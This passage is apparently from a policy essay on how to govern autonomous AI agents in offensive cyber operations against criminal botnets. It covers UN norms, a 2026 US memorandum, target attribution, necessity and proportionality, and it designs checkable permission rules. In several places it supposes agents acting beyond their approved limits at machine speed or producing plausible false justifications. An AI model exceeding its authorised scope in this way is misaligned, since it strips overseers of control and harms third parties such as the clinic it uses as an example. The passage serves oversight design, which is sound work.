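The UN norms are easier to turn into prohibitions because some of them name targets. A group of government experts agreed 11 voluntary norms of responsible state behaviour in cyberspace in 2015, and the General Assembly called on all states to follow them. One is that states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure or otherwise impair its service to the public. Another is that states should not harm emergency response teams, the technical staff who handle serious cyber incidents for a country, or use their own teams for attacks.

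The norm against harming response teams is close to an ideal prohibition for a machine. There are few such teams, most of them are publicly known, and an agent pursuing criminals has no good reason to access their systems. Disabling a team would also remove the people best able to limit the damage if an operation went wrong.

Critical infrastructure is harder to put off limits. The norm covers only activity that is "contrary to its obligations under international law", so a government that considers its operation lawful can argue that the norm does not apply. The norm also covers only intentional harm, and nobody in the botnet case intends to harm the clinic. Each state decides which of its own infrastructure is critical. UN members singled out healthcare in 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, but a clinic's booking system might still count as critical in one country and not in its neighbour.

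The law of armed conflict is binding and gives medical services much stronger protection, but it applies only during an armed conflict, and limited force is mostly used outside one. The rule specific to cyber operations that best fits the clinic is therefore voluntary. A rule-writer can correct this by adopting that norm without its qualifications, so that the agent may not impair a medical service, regardless of what anyone intends or what the lawyers conclude.

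The UN talks have continued, but slowly. The Global Mechanism replaced a working group that finished in 2025. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes it as a permanent forum for states. The Mechanism held its first substantive plenary in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. According to the meeting summary in UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, delegates spent part of the week disputing how the chair should appoint the leaders of the thematic groups and whether governments should be able to exclude outside organisations.

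In the debate on threats, delegates repeatedly said that AI speeds up malicious operations and helps attackers with few resources. They also wanted to avoid duplicating other UN talks, including those on AI governance. That is sensible, but autonomous cyber agents belong to both subjects and could end up with no forum of their own. The best candidate is a thematic group on emerging threats to critical infrastructure, led by Australia and Egypt. The chair circulated guiding questions for the thematic groups in mid-November. *From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026) examines what future talks on military AI could learn from the cyber talks about cooperation and accountability. The 11 norms predate autonomous agents and do not currently mention them.

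### The American memorandum of August 2026

A national rule set has to be more specific than a UN norm, and the United States now has a public one. On 12 August 2026 President Trump signed the memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (White House, 2026). It creates a programme in which vetted American companies use cyber tools against criminal organisations abroad, under federal control. The Department of Justice and the Department of Homeland Security each appoint one of the programme's two directors. The memorandum does not mention AI agents, but its limits would apply to any agent that a company used.

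The most important limit is that the directors may not approve an action with a "Critical Outcome", meaning one that is "likely" to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force or armed attack under international law. The memorandum does not give a probability for "likely". If it means more likely than not, as it ordinarily does, the directors could approve an operation with a 30 per cent chance of killing someone.

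The answer also depends on whether the directors assess each shutdown or the whole operation. Suppose that shutting down each of the 50 servers carries a 2 per cent chance of seriously injuring somebody, and that these chances are independent. Each shutdown is unlikely to injure anyone, but the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. All 50 shutdowns therefore pass if the directors assess them one at a time, but the operation fails if they assess it as a whole. When an agent can work through the list in an afternoon, the directors should assess the whole operation.

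Many serious harms are not Critical Outcomes. Deleting the clinic's records would qualify only if it was likely to cause a patient serious harm. Breaching another country's sovereignty would not qualify. The programme must still respect America's international obligations, and the Department of Justice reviews activity that involves them, but the government's own lawyers decide what those obligations are.

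It is also unclear whether the ban is absolute. Cooper and Chertoff (2026) point out in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* that the memorandum does not state whether someone more senior may approve what the directors may not. If so, the limit on Critical Outcomes is a requirement for higher approval, not a prohibition. A designer would need to know which it is, because software would block a prohibited action but refer one that needs higher approval upwards.

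The directors must review every "operations package" and give written approval and direction before a company acts. The memorandum does not define a package, so one could cover a single server, or all 50 plus anything else the agent discovers along the way. Only a narrow package does much to control an agent, because in approving a broad one the directors would be approving the agent's later decisions as well as its targets. The memorandum also tells the programme's managers to use automation to streamline the work "wherever appropriate". If they automate more of the preparation, less human review would go into each package before the directors sign it.

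Once an operation is under way, a company that discovers activity beyond what the directors approved must also stop the operation, limit the consequences and notify the government. The examples given are all American, such as accidentally targeting a system inside the United States. This duty protects a foreign clinic only if the approved package put it off limits, and nobody has to tell the clinic or its government. The duty also begins only when the company discovers the problem. An agent taking three actions a second would take another 360 in the two minutes before a supervisor noticed, so a company using agents needs software that automatically detects the overstep and stops the agent.

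The other duty is to notify the government on forming a reasonable belief that an approved operation "may" have a Critical Outcome. "May" is a much lower threshold than "likely", so this test is the more protective of the two. Clarke, Daskal and Kelleher (2026) note in *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime* that many of the programme's key details remain to be developed. One gap is that the duty to notify does not come with a duty to pause, which a rule-writer should add. If an agent must stop when it strays onto an American laptop, it should also stop while officials consider whether it might kill somebody.

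The memorandum also requires officials to assume that a foreign criminal group is not part of a government, or "wholly" operated under one's direction, unless "clear intelligence" establishes the connection. This is practical, because many gangs have some contact with government officials, and the programme would have few targets if a rumour of state backing were enough to protect them. Cooper and Chertoff think the presumption may even signal that proxies, groups that attack on a government's behalf, are a priority.

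But to avoid a confrontation between states, the rule should require proof that a group is not under state control, rather than presume it. Under the presumption, a group that takes half its orders from an intelligence service remains a legitimate target, and at the July plenary governments described the lines between state operations, criminals and activists as increasingly blurred. Software would make the problem worse, because a program can apply the presumption by looking for a record of state control and proceeding if it finds none, when the record may be missing only because nobody has investigated. The rule should at least require a dated search by a named analyst before the presumption applies.

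The directors had 60 days, until 11 October, to issue operating procedures that would fill many of these gaps. It is not publicly clear whether they did. Four days after the deadline, *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the administration was still moving to staff the programme's leadership and that payment and legal protection for companies remained unresolved. No announcement of the procedures had drawn notice by early December. They may exist but be unpublished, since parts of them must follow a classified annex. The first status report is due in February 2027, and the memorandum requires the directors to send it only to two White House officials.

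### The case for the programme and against it

The administration argues that the government has underused American companies' skills and capacity while criminals defraud Americans from abroad. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) presents the programme as a way for law enforcement to disrupt groups that attack Americans from foreign jurisdictions. This justification passes Brunstetter's test only where the host country's police won't act, and the memorandum does not require anyone to ask them first.

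Supporters can also point to federal control of the programme. Cooper and Chertoff find it closer to ordinary defence contracting than to "hack back", in which victims of cybercrime retaliate on their own authority. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* describes the programme as part of a renewed effort to deter and disrupt America's adversaries, but says it lacks details that will "make or break the effort".

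Some critics object to the principle. An essay in Lawfare, published before the memorandum, describes offensive cyber operations as acts of warfare that only government agencies have traditionally carried out. The Contrarian compares the programme to hiring a private team to fly abroad, break into an office and wreck it. The comparison is fair about consent, because few governments would accept such a break-in, but less fair about harm, since a server can usually be restored and hackers don't have to confront the people in the building. The administration also seemed reluctant earlier in the year. After the March strategy came out, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said he was not talking about companies "engaging in a cyber offensive campaign", CyberScoop reported.

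Other critics worry about the consequences. *License to Hack?* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that criminals routinely route their operations through other people's systems. A company that disrupts an innocent party's system could still face a civil claim. The firm also expects retaliation. When the FBI moved against Flax Typhoon, a hacking group based in China, the hackers responded with a flood of traffic and stopped only when they learned that they were fighting the FBI. A contractor would not have that deterrent. Steptoe, another law firm, warns that poorly controlled operations could escalate the campaigns that hostile states run with criminals.

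The sharpest warnings concern AI. Crowell & Moring expect autonomous tools to outpace human oversight and exceed their approved limits "at machine speed". Cooper and Chertoff add that the programme relies on an exemption in the main American anti-hacking statute for lawfully authorized law-enforcement activity, and that no court has squarely decided whether the exemption covers a private company acting for the government. An agent that bypassed its limits would by definition be acting outside government supervision, so its owner could lose whatever protection the exemption gives. This risk gives companies a strong reason to keep their agents within the approved limits. It may also deter the most capable companies from taking part, since Bailey (2026), in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, doubts that executives at large companies will accept such ill-defined risks.

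### Prohibitions that software can check

Some of the limits from the law, the norms and the memorandum require a machine only to compare a proposed action with a record, while others require it to make a prediction, which is much more demanding.

| Prohibition | How software could check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Never touch an emergency response team's systems | Compare the target's address with a protected list | The list goes out of date |
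| Never act in a country without an entry in the legal table | Look up where the server is | Location records contain errors |
| Never act without written approval | Match the target, action and date to the approval | The approval may be too broad |
| Never impair a medical service | Compare the target with a list, then check what else runs on it | Shared servers hide their other users |
| Never do anything likely to cause death or serious injury | No record is enough; someone has to forecast the effects | The forecast may be wrong, and "likely" has no number |
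| Never use force in the legal sense | Someone has to forecast the effects and then apply disputed law | Governments disagree about the threshold |

A protected address list is the simplest of these checks. The list exists before the operation, the check takes a fraction of a second, and a reviewer can repeat it afterwards and get the same answer. The result doesn't depend on the agent's opinion of the target, so a fabricated finding can't remove an address's protection.

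The clinic shows the limits of the method. It may have rented cheap space on the gang's server from a reseller without knowing who else was using the machine. A list of medical systems might include the clinic's own office network but miss the rented server. Governments are also wary of sharing complete lists of their critical systems, because the lists would be useful to attackers. A rule-writer can instead let the agent act only on servers that a person has approved. This protects every system that nobody has thought about, but it doesn't protect the clinic if its server is among the 50 approved.

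When a prohibition depends on a forecast, the usual remedy is to substitute something observable. Instead of banning actions likely to injure someone, the rule could forbid disabling any server that has handled traffic for a medical, power, water or emergency service in the past 30 days. Software can check this if it has access to the traffic. The rule would sometimes protect servers it shouldn't, such as a gang's server that recently hosted a pharmacy's advertisement, and it would sometimes miss a server whose failure injures someone in a way nobody foresaw.

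A substitute should therefore supplement the forecast, not replace it. The official who writes the rule can encourage an honest forecast by setting a figure for "likely", such as a 1 per cent chance of serious injury across the whole operation, and naming the person who must make the estimate. That person would still need to know what each of the 50 servers does and who depends on it.

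## Showing that the target is right and force is needed

An agent can respect every prohibition and still disable the wrong server, or disable the right one when an email to the hosting company would have worked. Before an operation starts, officials have to establish who is responsible for the wrongdoing, which machines that group uses, and why milder means would not be enough. Someone with the authority to decide then has to be satisfied with their answers. This has to happen in advance because an agent may finish its target list before anyone notices a mistake, whereas a human team can revise its answers as it works through the list.

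### Who did it

Attribution means working out who is responsible for an act. An investigator may know which server sent the commands to the hijacked routers without knowing who operated it, or know the operator without knowing whether a government gave the orders. Evidence about the server usually comes from the network, but evidence about a sponsor often has to come from elsewhere, such as payment records or an informant.

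How much a state has to know depends on what it plans to do. It mainly needs to know what a server does to switch off one that controls a botnet, but to put pressure on a government for sheltering the gang behind the botnet, it needs to know what that government knew and ordered. A rule-writer can limit an agent to actions that depend only on what a server does, and leave to people any action that depends on naming a sponsor. Someone still has to consider sponsorship before the agent starts, because asking the local police for help is pointless if they are protecting the gang.

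Autonomous agents also make attribution harder. Baldoni (2026), in *Fighting AI with AI*, notes that governments already hide behind proxies and false flags when people carry out the attack. With an agent, investigators must also find out whether somebody ordered the harmful behaviour or the agent strayed, malfunctioned or fell under someone else's control. A state harmed by a stray agent has a real injury but a much weaker case for treating it as a deliberate attack.

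### Which machines

Suppose a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, examines the 1,000 suspect servers in the botnet case. It correctly flags 95 per cent of the gang's servers and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. On average it flags 0.95 × 50 = 47.5 of the gang's servers and 0.02 × 950 = 19 innocent ones. So about 29 per cent of the flagged servers (19 of 66.5) are innocent.

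A 2 per cent error rate has this effect because innocent servers outnumber the gang's by 19 to 1. If half of the 1,000 suspects belonged to the gang, the same classifier would flag 475 of the gang's servers and 10 innocent ones, so about 2 per cent of the flagged servers would be innocent. An official who hears that the classifier wrongly flags 2 per cent of innocent servers is likely to think the target list is far more accurate than it is. The rule should cap the share of flagged servers that are innocent.

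A second check can greatly reduce that share. In the table, the agent may act only on servers that both checks flag, and each check has the error rates given above.

| Checks | Gang servers flagged | Innocent servers flagged | Share of hits that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 47.5 | 19 | 29% |
| A second, independent check | 45.1 | 0.4 | 0.8% |
| A second check that repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 45.1 | 9.5 | 17% |
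| The same classifier run again on the same data | 47.5 | 19 | 29% |

The second check is independent of the first if it is no more likely to flag an innocent server when the first has already flagged it. Checks that use the same evidence are rarely independent. A company that sends software updates to thousands of routers may produce traffic much like the gang's, so if one classifier trained on traffic flags the company's server, another probably would too. Asking another copy of the same agent to confirm a target also adds very little evidence. Rental and payment records would make a better second check, since the company has no reason to appear in the gang's accounts.

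Even two independent checks leave about a 32 per cent chance that at least one innocent server ends up on the list (1 − 0.9996⁹⁵⁰). They also miss about five of the gang's servers, compared with two or three for a single check. The extra misses are usually worth accepting, because the state can come back for a missed server.

A human reviewer counts as an independent check only if the reviewer examines the evidence before seeing the agent's verdict. Otherwise the reviewer may defer to it. At two to ten minutes a server, reviewing the 66 or 67 flagged servers would take about 2 to 11 hours, compared with 33 to 167 hours for all 1,000.

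The error rates are estimates too. If testers try the classifier on 100 innocent servers and it flags two, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 7 per cent. At that rate it would flag an average of 66.5 innocent servers, and 58 per cent of the hits would be wrong. The gang may also change how it works after the test, or plant evidence that points to someone else. A cautious rule would use the upper end of the plausible range for the error rate and require a new test whenever the gang's behaviour changes.

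The clinic gains nothing from better identification, because a classifier that flags its server has made no mistake.

### Why milder means will not do

The philosopher Suzanne Uniacke reads last resort as a requirement of necessity with two steps. Officials first ask whether they need to use force at all, and then whether they need to use as much as they propose. Her reading is better than "after everything else has failed", which cannot be right because, as Walzer pointed out, there is always something else to try.

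In one of Uniacke's examples, children are suffering from the heat in a locked car, and a would-be rescuer has a screwdriver and somebody else's valuable antique war club. Using the screwdriver would do less damage, but it is much less reliable against toughened glass and time is short, so the rescuer may use the club without trying the screwdriver first. If there is also a brick that would work just as well, using the club is wrong because it does needless damage. A state likewise need not try a milder means first if it has good reason to think that means would be too slow or unreliable.

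Uniacke argues against the philosopher Uwe Steinhoff's proposal to merge necessity into proportionality. In Uniacke's view, necessity is mainly a prediction about what will happen, whereas proportionality compares the value of what an act achieves with the harm it does. An English case of 1884 illustrates the difference. Two shipwrecked sailors had killed and eaten a cabin boy. The jury accepted that they would otherwise have died before rescue came, but the court still refused to treat the killing as the lesser evil. Whoever is right, a rule-writer should keep the two questions separate, because a reviewer can compare a prediction with what happened, and a single box marked "justified on balance" would make that much harder.

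The simplest way to make necessity checkable is a ranked list of alternatives, each with a time limit. For the botnet case it might run as follows, with illustrative times:

1. Ask the hosting company to suspend the server, and allow 48 hours.
2. Ask the host country's police to seize it, and allow ten days.
3. Ask internet providers at home to block traffic between the server and the hijacked routers, and allow three days to see whether this works.
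4. Let the agent suspend the server temporarily, after saving a working copy.
5. Let the agent wipe the server.

Officials must be able to depart from the list. They should skip the first step if the hosting company is working with the gang and would pass on the warning, and stop if an informant offers the gang's passwords to the police. If the temporary suspension works, the agent has no reason to go on to step five. Reaching the end of the list should never count as permission by itself.

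An official can use a test of imminence to decide when to skip a step. Brunstetter and Braun allow limited force against an imminent threat that police-style measures cannot deal with. To make this checkable, the official can compare the time until the harm with the time that milder means would need. If the gang will attack a hospital network in three days and the police need ten, the police will be too late to prevent the attack. If the police need only two days, the agent has to wait.

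This test works poorly for ordinary fraud, because the harm is already happening and the threat would count as imminent from the first hour. It makes more sense to ask how much waiting would cost. If the gang steals $50,000 a day, waiting ten days for the police costs its victims $500,000. However long the wait, someone still has to make a value judgement about whether avoiding an operation on foreign soil is worth the loss.

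Officials should also have to record, before the operation, why each milder means will not do. The reasons should be ones a reviewer can check, such as "We wrote to the hosting company on 3 March and had no reply by 5 March." An official who writes "The company is unlikely to cooperate" should add the evidence for it. Software can confirm that each alternative has a signed and dated entry, but only a person can judge whether the reasons are good. The agent should not write the record unaided, since a language model can produce plausible reasons for almost anything. The record's main weakness is that officials who run similar operations every month will be tempted to copy the last set of reasons.

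### The case for constant contact

Some strategists think the principle of last resort rests on a misunderstanding of cyberspace. The American scholars Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett set out the fullest version of this view in their 2022 book *Cyber Persistence Theory*. They argue that networks keep states in constant contact with their adversaries, and that states make gains through many small operations that add up. Years of data theft can shift the balance of power even if no single theft justifies a war. Threatening to punish a serious attack does little to stop a rival who never needs to commit one, and a state that acts only after each incident leaves the initiative to its rivals. In their view, states should therefore keep finding and disrupting rivals' operations, a doctrine known as persistent engagement. US Cyber Command adopted it in 2018.

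The doctrine is right that hostile activity in cyberspace continues in peacetime, and that restraint has drawbacks which a list of alternatives can hide. Much of what it recommends also needs no last-resort test, because it doesn't involve using force against anyone. For example, Cyber Command searches allies' networks at their invitation and publishes samples of malware so that others can block it.

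Disabling somebody else's server is different, because constant contact between rivals does not show that this server, in this country, has to be disabled today. If a rival's continuing activity is always a sufficient cause, the cause never lapses, and Coady's demand for genuine reluctance never applies. Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett think that rivals have tacitly accepted competition below the level of armed conflict. Even if rivals have accepted it, the clinic has not, and the three countries where the gang rents its servers may not have either.

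Constant contact can even weaken the case for force, because a state that has watched a gang for a year has had time to approach the police and the hosting companies. In October 2020 the Washington Post reported that Cyber Command had disrupted TrickBot, a criminal botnet of more than a million computers, to protect the coming American election. That same month Microsoft obtained an American court order against many of the botnet's servers. The botnet survived both efforts. The military operation may still have been worthwhile, since it came first and the election was weeks away, but the court order was clearly an alternative to compare it with.

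Defenders of persistent engagement can object that rivals will keep acting while officials do the paperwork. A rule-writer can partly address this by splitting the test in two. Officials would show once, for the whole campaign, why the police and the hosting companies cannot cope with this gang, and that finding would expire after perhaps 60 days. Within that period, each server would still need its own evidence, and the agent would still have to use the mildest method that works. Officials would not have to make the same argument 50 times, but the campaign finding would matter much more, because an agent could disrupt thousands of servers under it in 60 days, far more than a human team could.

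### Who may decide

An agent holds no office, and no court or legislature can hold it accountable, so it cannot be the legitimate authority that the just-war tests require. Officials can still choose how much to decide in advance and how much to leave to the agent.

When each operation needs approval, a named official sees the evidence and agrees to a particular action. The August 2026 memorandum takes this approach. This works well for the botnet case, where a delay of a day or two causes financial losses but probably no deaths. But an official who faces hundreds of requests will start to approve them without reading them.

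Standing authority lets an agent take certain actions without asking, within limits that officials set beforehand. Baldoni argues that governments should let companies that host AI agents take narrow, reversible steps on systems they control, such as revoking an agent's access or suspending it. Governments should also authorize some categories of defensive action in advance, but entering an adversary's or a third country's systems should require government authorization. Ownership is a useful dividing line because software can usually check it from a record. A company that cuts off one of its own machines by mistake can also apologise and switch it back on more easily than if the machine were in another country.

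An interruption can cause harm that remains after the agent reverses it. The agent can restore the clinic's server in a minute, but that doesn't help a patient who missed an appointment while it was down. A standing authority should therefore limit how long each interruption may last, as well as require that the agent can undo it.

Under full delegation, officials give the agent a goal and let it choose the targets and methods. The official who signs is still responsible, but has decided very little about what the agent does. One way to tell delegation from standing authority is to ask the official to describe, before signing, every kind of action the approval allows. An official can do this for a standing authority such as "suspend any server on this list for up to an hour", but not for a delegation such as "neutralize the group".

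The usual argument for delegation is speed. In *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) describe a "governance latency gap", in which a system can stay safe only by acting faster than people can approve. A power grid may need to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds, while approval takes minutes or longer. Yazdinejad and colleagues conclude that people have to exercise their authority earlier, when they design the system and set its limits.

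That is convincing for a substation, and no sensible rule would make a grid's defences wait for human approval. But Yazdinejad and colleagues also describe fully agentic defence as largely conceptual or at an early stage. In their scenario, the system may isolate parts of the network, but it needs human authorization to change the logic of the relays that protect the equipment. They also warn that a defensive step on one grid can disrupt neighbouring systems across a border before anyone there knows.

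The argument from speed is much weaker for an operation inside somebody else's network. The state chooses when to act against the botnet, and finding the 50 servers is slow work. The case is harder when an attack is already under way. Suppose the gang uses the 40,000 routers to attack a hospital network, the hospital's own defences are failing, and shutting down the control servers is the only fast remedy. Officials can prepare for this by identifying the servers beforehand and approving a temporary suspension that the agent may carry out only if such an attack begins. The need for speed is therefore a reason to authorize action against named targets in advance, but not to let the agent pick new ones during a crisis.

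### Directive 3000.09

The United States has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012, but it does not cover cyber agents. The current version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It applies to lethal and non-lethal force and requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over that force. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them.

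None of this applies to cyber agents, because the directive excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", which on a plain reading include the Army's ECHOTRIBBLE agents. A Pentagon official said in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) that the original 2012 version also excluded cyber systems, and pointed to a number of other policies, so such agents are not without rules. But a 2018 presidential memorandum on offensive cyber operations is classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether the other rules require anything comparable.

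On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, and required a review every year after that. No updated text was publicly known by early December. The memorandum does not specify whether the update should keep the cyber exclusion. It requires all AI in national security to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. This requirement covers cyber agents, but it does not specify who must approve them or what evidence the approvers need.

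Much of the public debate about the update concerns definitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat a software "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favours a more modest revision. A broader definition of a weapon would not by itself bring cyber agents under the directive, because it has a separate exclusion for cyberspace capabilities.

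In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would also require a way for people to intervene, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. Those records would help in the botnet case, where a reviewer needs to know why the agent flagged each server. But if Congress also copied the directive's scope, the review requirement would still not cover cyber agents.

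A rule-writer can borrow from the directive without waiting for either. The directive exempts some supervised systems from senior review when they defend bases, or vehicles and vessels with people on board, against attacks that leave little time to respond, provided they fire only at objects, not people. This narrow exception for speed does not cover striking the place the attack came from.

An autonomous weapon must also complete its task within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get input from its operator before continuing. For the botnet agent, those limits could be 48 hours, the countries in the approved plan and a signed list of 50 servers. If the agent found another server, it would have to ask its operator before acting on it.

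## Weighing the harm an operation may do

An operation against the right servers, after milder means have failed, can still do more harm than the crime it stops. Proportionality requires officials to compare the two harms before they act. If an agent will carry out the operation, they also have to turn the result into limits that the permission layer can check.

### Expected harm and expected good

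Nobody knows exactly what an operation will do, so officials have to weight each possible harm by its probability, as in the example of the strike that might start a war. *Moral Sunk Costs*, a philosophy paper about harm already done, calls an act disproportionate if its expected moral costs outweigh its expected moral benefits. Suppose the clinic in the botnet case has a backup for its booking system, but there is a 10 per cent chance the backup fails and the clinic loses a day's 200 appointments. The expected loss is 0.10 × 200 = 20 appointments.

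Only future benefits count. In *Proportionality and Time*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan (2015) argues that defence aims to prevent harm, so past attacks matter only as evidence of what is coming. He calls it a misunderstanding to say, as former president Jimmy Carter did just before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, that a war's violence must be proportional to the injury already suffered. If the gang steals $50,000 a day and needs a week to replace its servers, the operation prevents about $350,000 of theft, however much the gang stole last year.

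The test for resorting to force compares the whole operation's harm with its whole benefit, while the test for each act compares the harm of one shutdown with the benefit that shutdown adds. An operation can therefore pass the first test and still include a shutdown that fails the second. The 50 shutdowns prevent an average of $7,000 of theft each, but disabling the clinic's server may prevent much more or much less. If the other 49 shutdowns are enough to cut the gang off from its routers, disabling the clinic's server risks 20 expected appointments without preventing any more theft. If the gang could rebuild everything from that one server, most of the $350,000 in prevented theft depends on disabling it.

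The reverse can also happen, for example if 50 acceptable outages all hit one hosting company with two technicians. The law of self-defence has the same two levels. A state must keep its defensive operation proportionate as a whole, and in an armed conflict it must also follow the rules for each attack, as O'Meara (2025) explains in *Exploring the Necessity and Proportionality of Self-Defense in the Cyber Context*. That law does not govern an operation against thieves, but a rule-writer can copy its structure.

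### Which goods and harms count

In *Proportionality in the Morality of War* (2005), Hurka argues that only benefits contained in the just cause count. A war may end a recession or speed up research, but neither can help justify killing. *Proportionality And Just Cause* (2014) gives a clearer example, in which an aggressor's success may be good for the aggressor but can't offset the harm to the victims. In the botnet case, officials may count the theft they prevent, because it is a wrongful loss, but not a contractor's fee or the chance to try out a new agent.

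Hurka adds that some benefits, such as deterring other aggressors, count only when a state already has a sufficient cause. So if stopping this gang already justifies an operation, discouraging other gangs could add to the case for it, but officials could not attack a harmless group to set an example.

Harms have no such restriction. Economic damage counts against a war even though economic gain doesn't count in its favour, so the hosting company's repair bill belongs in the calculation. Hurka later gave more weight to the harms an act directly causes than to any benefits it produces. On that view, an operation whose benefits only equal the harms it directly causes is wrong. Hurka also cites a more permissive view from the philosopher Douglas Lackey, who thinks a war for a just cause is proportionate unless it does "a great deal more harm than good". A rule-writer has to choose between these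 views and write the choice down, or officials will apply different ones.

The gang complicates the count by sharing a server with the clinic, much as guerrillas may hide among villagers. Some just-war writers put most of the responsibility for the villagers' deaths on the guerrillas, which would let the attacker discount those deaths. Under an addition to the Geneva Conventions, one side's use of civilians as shields does not release the other side from its duties. Hurka leaves the question open but notes that more discounting makes the test more permissive. An agent should count the clinic's losses in full, because the patients did not choose to share a server with the gang, and customers share servers so routinely that a discount would apply to almost every operation.

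The victims of the fraud may live in the acting state while the patients live abroad. Hurka lets a government at war give its own civilians somewhat more weight than enemy civilians, though less extra weight than it could give them when no killing is involved. He leaves aside civilians of neutral countries, the group the clinic's patients most resemble. The safest rule is to count a foreign appointment the same as a domestic one. Officials can test their judgment by asking whether they would accept a 10 per cent risk to a clinic in their own capital.

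Hurka also accepts that there are limits to what a state must sacrifice to spare civilians. It need not, for example, lose hundreds of soldiers to save a few civilians. This excuse is weak for an agent, because no operator's life is at risk and finding out who else uses a server usually takes only time and money.

### Harm without violence

Much of the damage from cyber operations involves no explosion or injury at the target. The Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025) notes that the harm may be cumulative, indirect or purely functional, meaning that a system stops working although nothing breaks. A forecast should cover at least these kinds:

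- Lost services: people can't use a system they depend on. Attacks on a supplier that stored radiotherapy data affected more than 40 American health systems, according to *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438*, and one of them could not treat over 200 cancer patients for more than a week.
- Lost data: records disappear, or nobody can reach them. When the NotPetya malware hit Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania health system, in 2017, staff lost access to patient histories and laboratory records, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Russian hackers charged in 2017 malware attack against Pennsylvania health system*.
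- Lost trust: people stop relying on a service even after it returns. Economists found that customers of firms hit by NotPetya became more likely to drop those firms as suppliers.
- Delayed care: patients get treatment late or somewhere else. The WannaCry malware of 2017 was not aimed at health care, yet it led to almost 20,000 cancelled appointments in Britain and cost £92 million, according to *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion*.
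- Repair costs: owners who did nothing wrong pay to clean and restore their machines.

An operation can also provoke retaliation or war, and the cost of that belongs in the total.

The radiotherapy case closely parallels the clinic's server because one shared system carried the work of many institutions. Harm can also reach institutions that share nothing with the target. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a systematic review, describes a study of hospitals near one that had been attacked. Among people whose hearts stopped outside hospital, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40 per cent to 4.5 per cent during the attack. This finding comes from one episode and can't be used to forecast others, but it shows why "200 appointments" is a poor measure by itself. Most of the 200 patients would only have to wait longer,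 but a delay could seriously harm one with an urgent condition.

### How far side effects have spread

Stuxnet spread far beyond its targets. Its makers built it to sabotage particular industrial controllers and, according to Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* (2011), aimed it at five organisations with a presence in Iran. But it also copied itself, and by the end of September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, around 60 per cent of them in Iran, and had seen infections in more than 155 countries. The true number of infected computers was probably higher, because the count left out those that could not contact the servers Symantec was monitoring.

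On the other side of the comparison, inspectors found in late 2009 that Iran's Natanz plant had stopped using 1,000 centrifuges, probably because of Stuxnet, according to the Iran Times. That is about 100 infected computers for each centrifuge. The ratio overstates the harm, because a computer with no such controllers attached probably kept working and only needed cleaning. Even so, tens of thousands of owners outside Iran had infected computers because of an operation that had nothing to do with them.

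Each copy of Stuxnet on a USB drive deleted itself after its third infection, but a limit on each copy does not limit the total number of infections. If every infection leads to three more, the eighth round alone adds 3⁸ = 6,561. Symantec traced about 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones.

NotPetya did far more damage. Russian military intelligence released it in June 2017 to cripple Ukrainian infrastructure, and it spread to global companies through their Ukrainian subsidiaries. Liberty Street Economics' *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021), a post by US Federal Reserve economists, puts the total damage at about $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk came to a halt, and the drug maker Merck could not supply vaccines to the American public health agency. The Justice Department's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* says that three victims alone (Heritage Valley, a FedEx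 subsidiary and a large American drug maker) lost nearly $1 billion. Heritage Valley lost its clinical systems for a week and its administrative systems for nearly a month.

NotPetya also harmed companies it never infected. The economists found that profitability fell by 1.3 percentage points among customers of the infected firms, relative to similar companies with no such supplier. The customers got through by spending cash and drawing on bank credit, for which the banks then charged them more. A forecast that counts only infected machines would miss all of this harm. NotPetya's makers wanted to cause disruption and took little care, so the attack is poor evidence of what a careful operation would do, but better evidence of how much an accident could cost.

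The FBI's removal of PlugX shows how narrow an operation can be. PlugX is malware that hackers working for the Chinese government used to steal information from thousands of computers. French police took control of the server that controlled it, Courthouse News reported, and the police and the FBI then used the malware's own functions to delete it. The Justice Department announced in January 2025 that the operation had removed the malware from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. Before starting, the FBI tested the deletion commands and found that they did not affect the computers' legitimate functions or collect their contents. A court issued nine warrants, the last of which expired on 3 January 2025.

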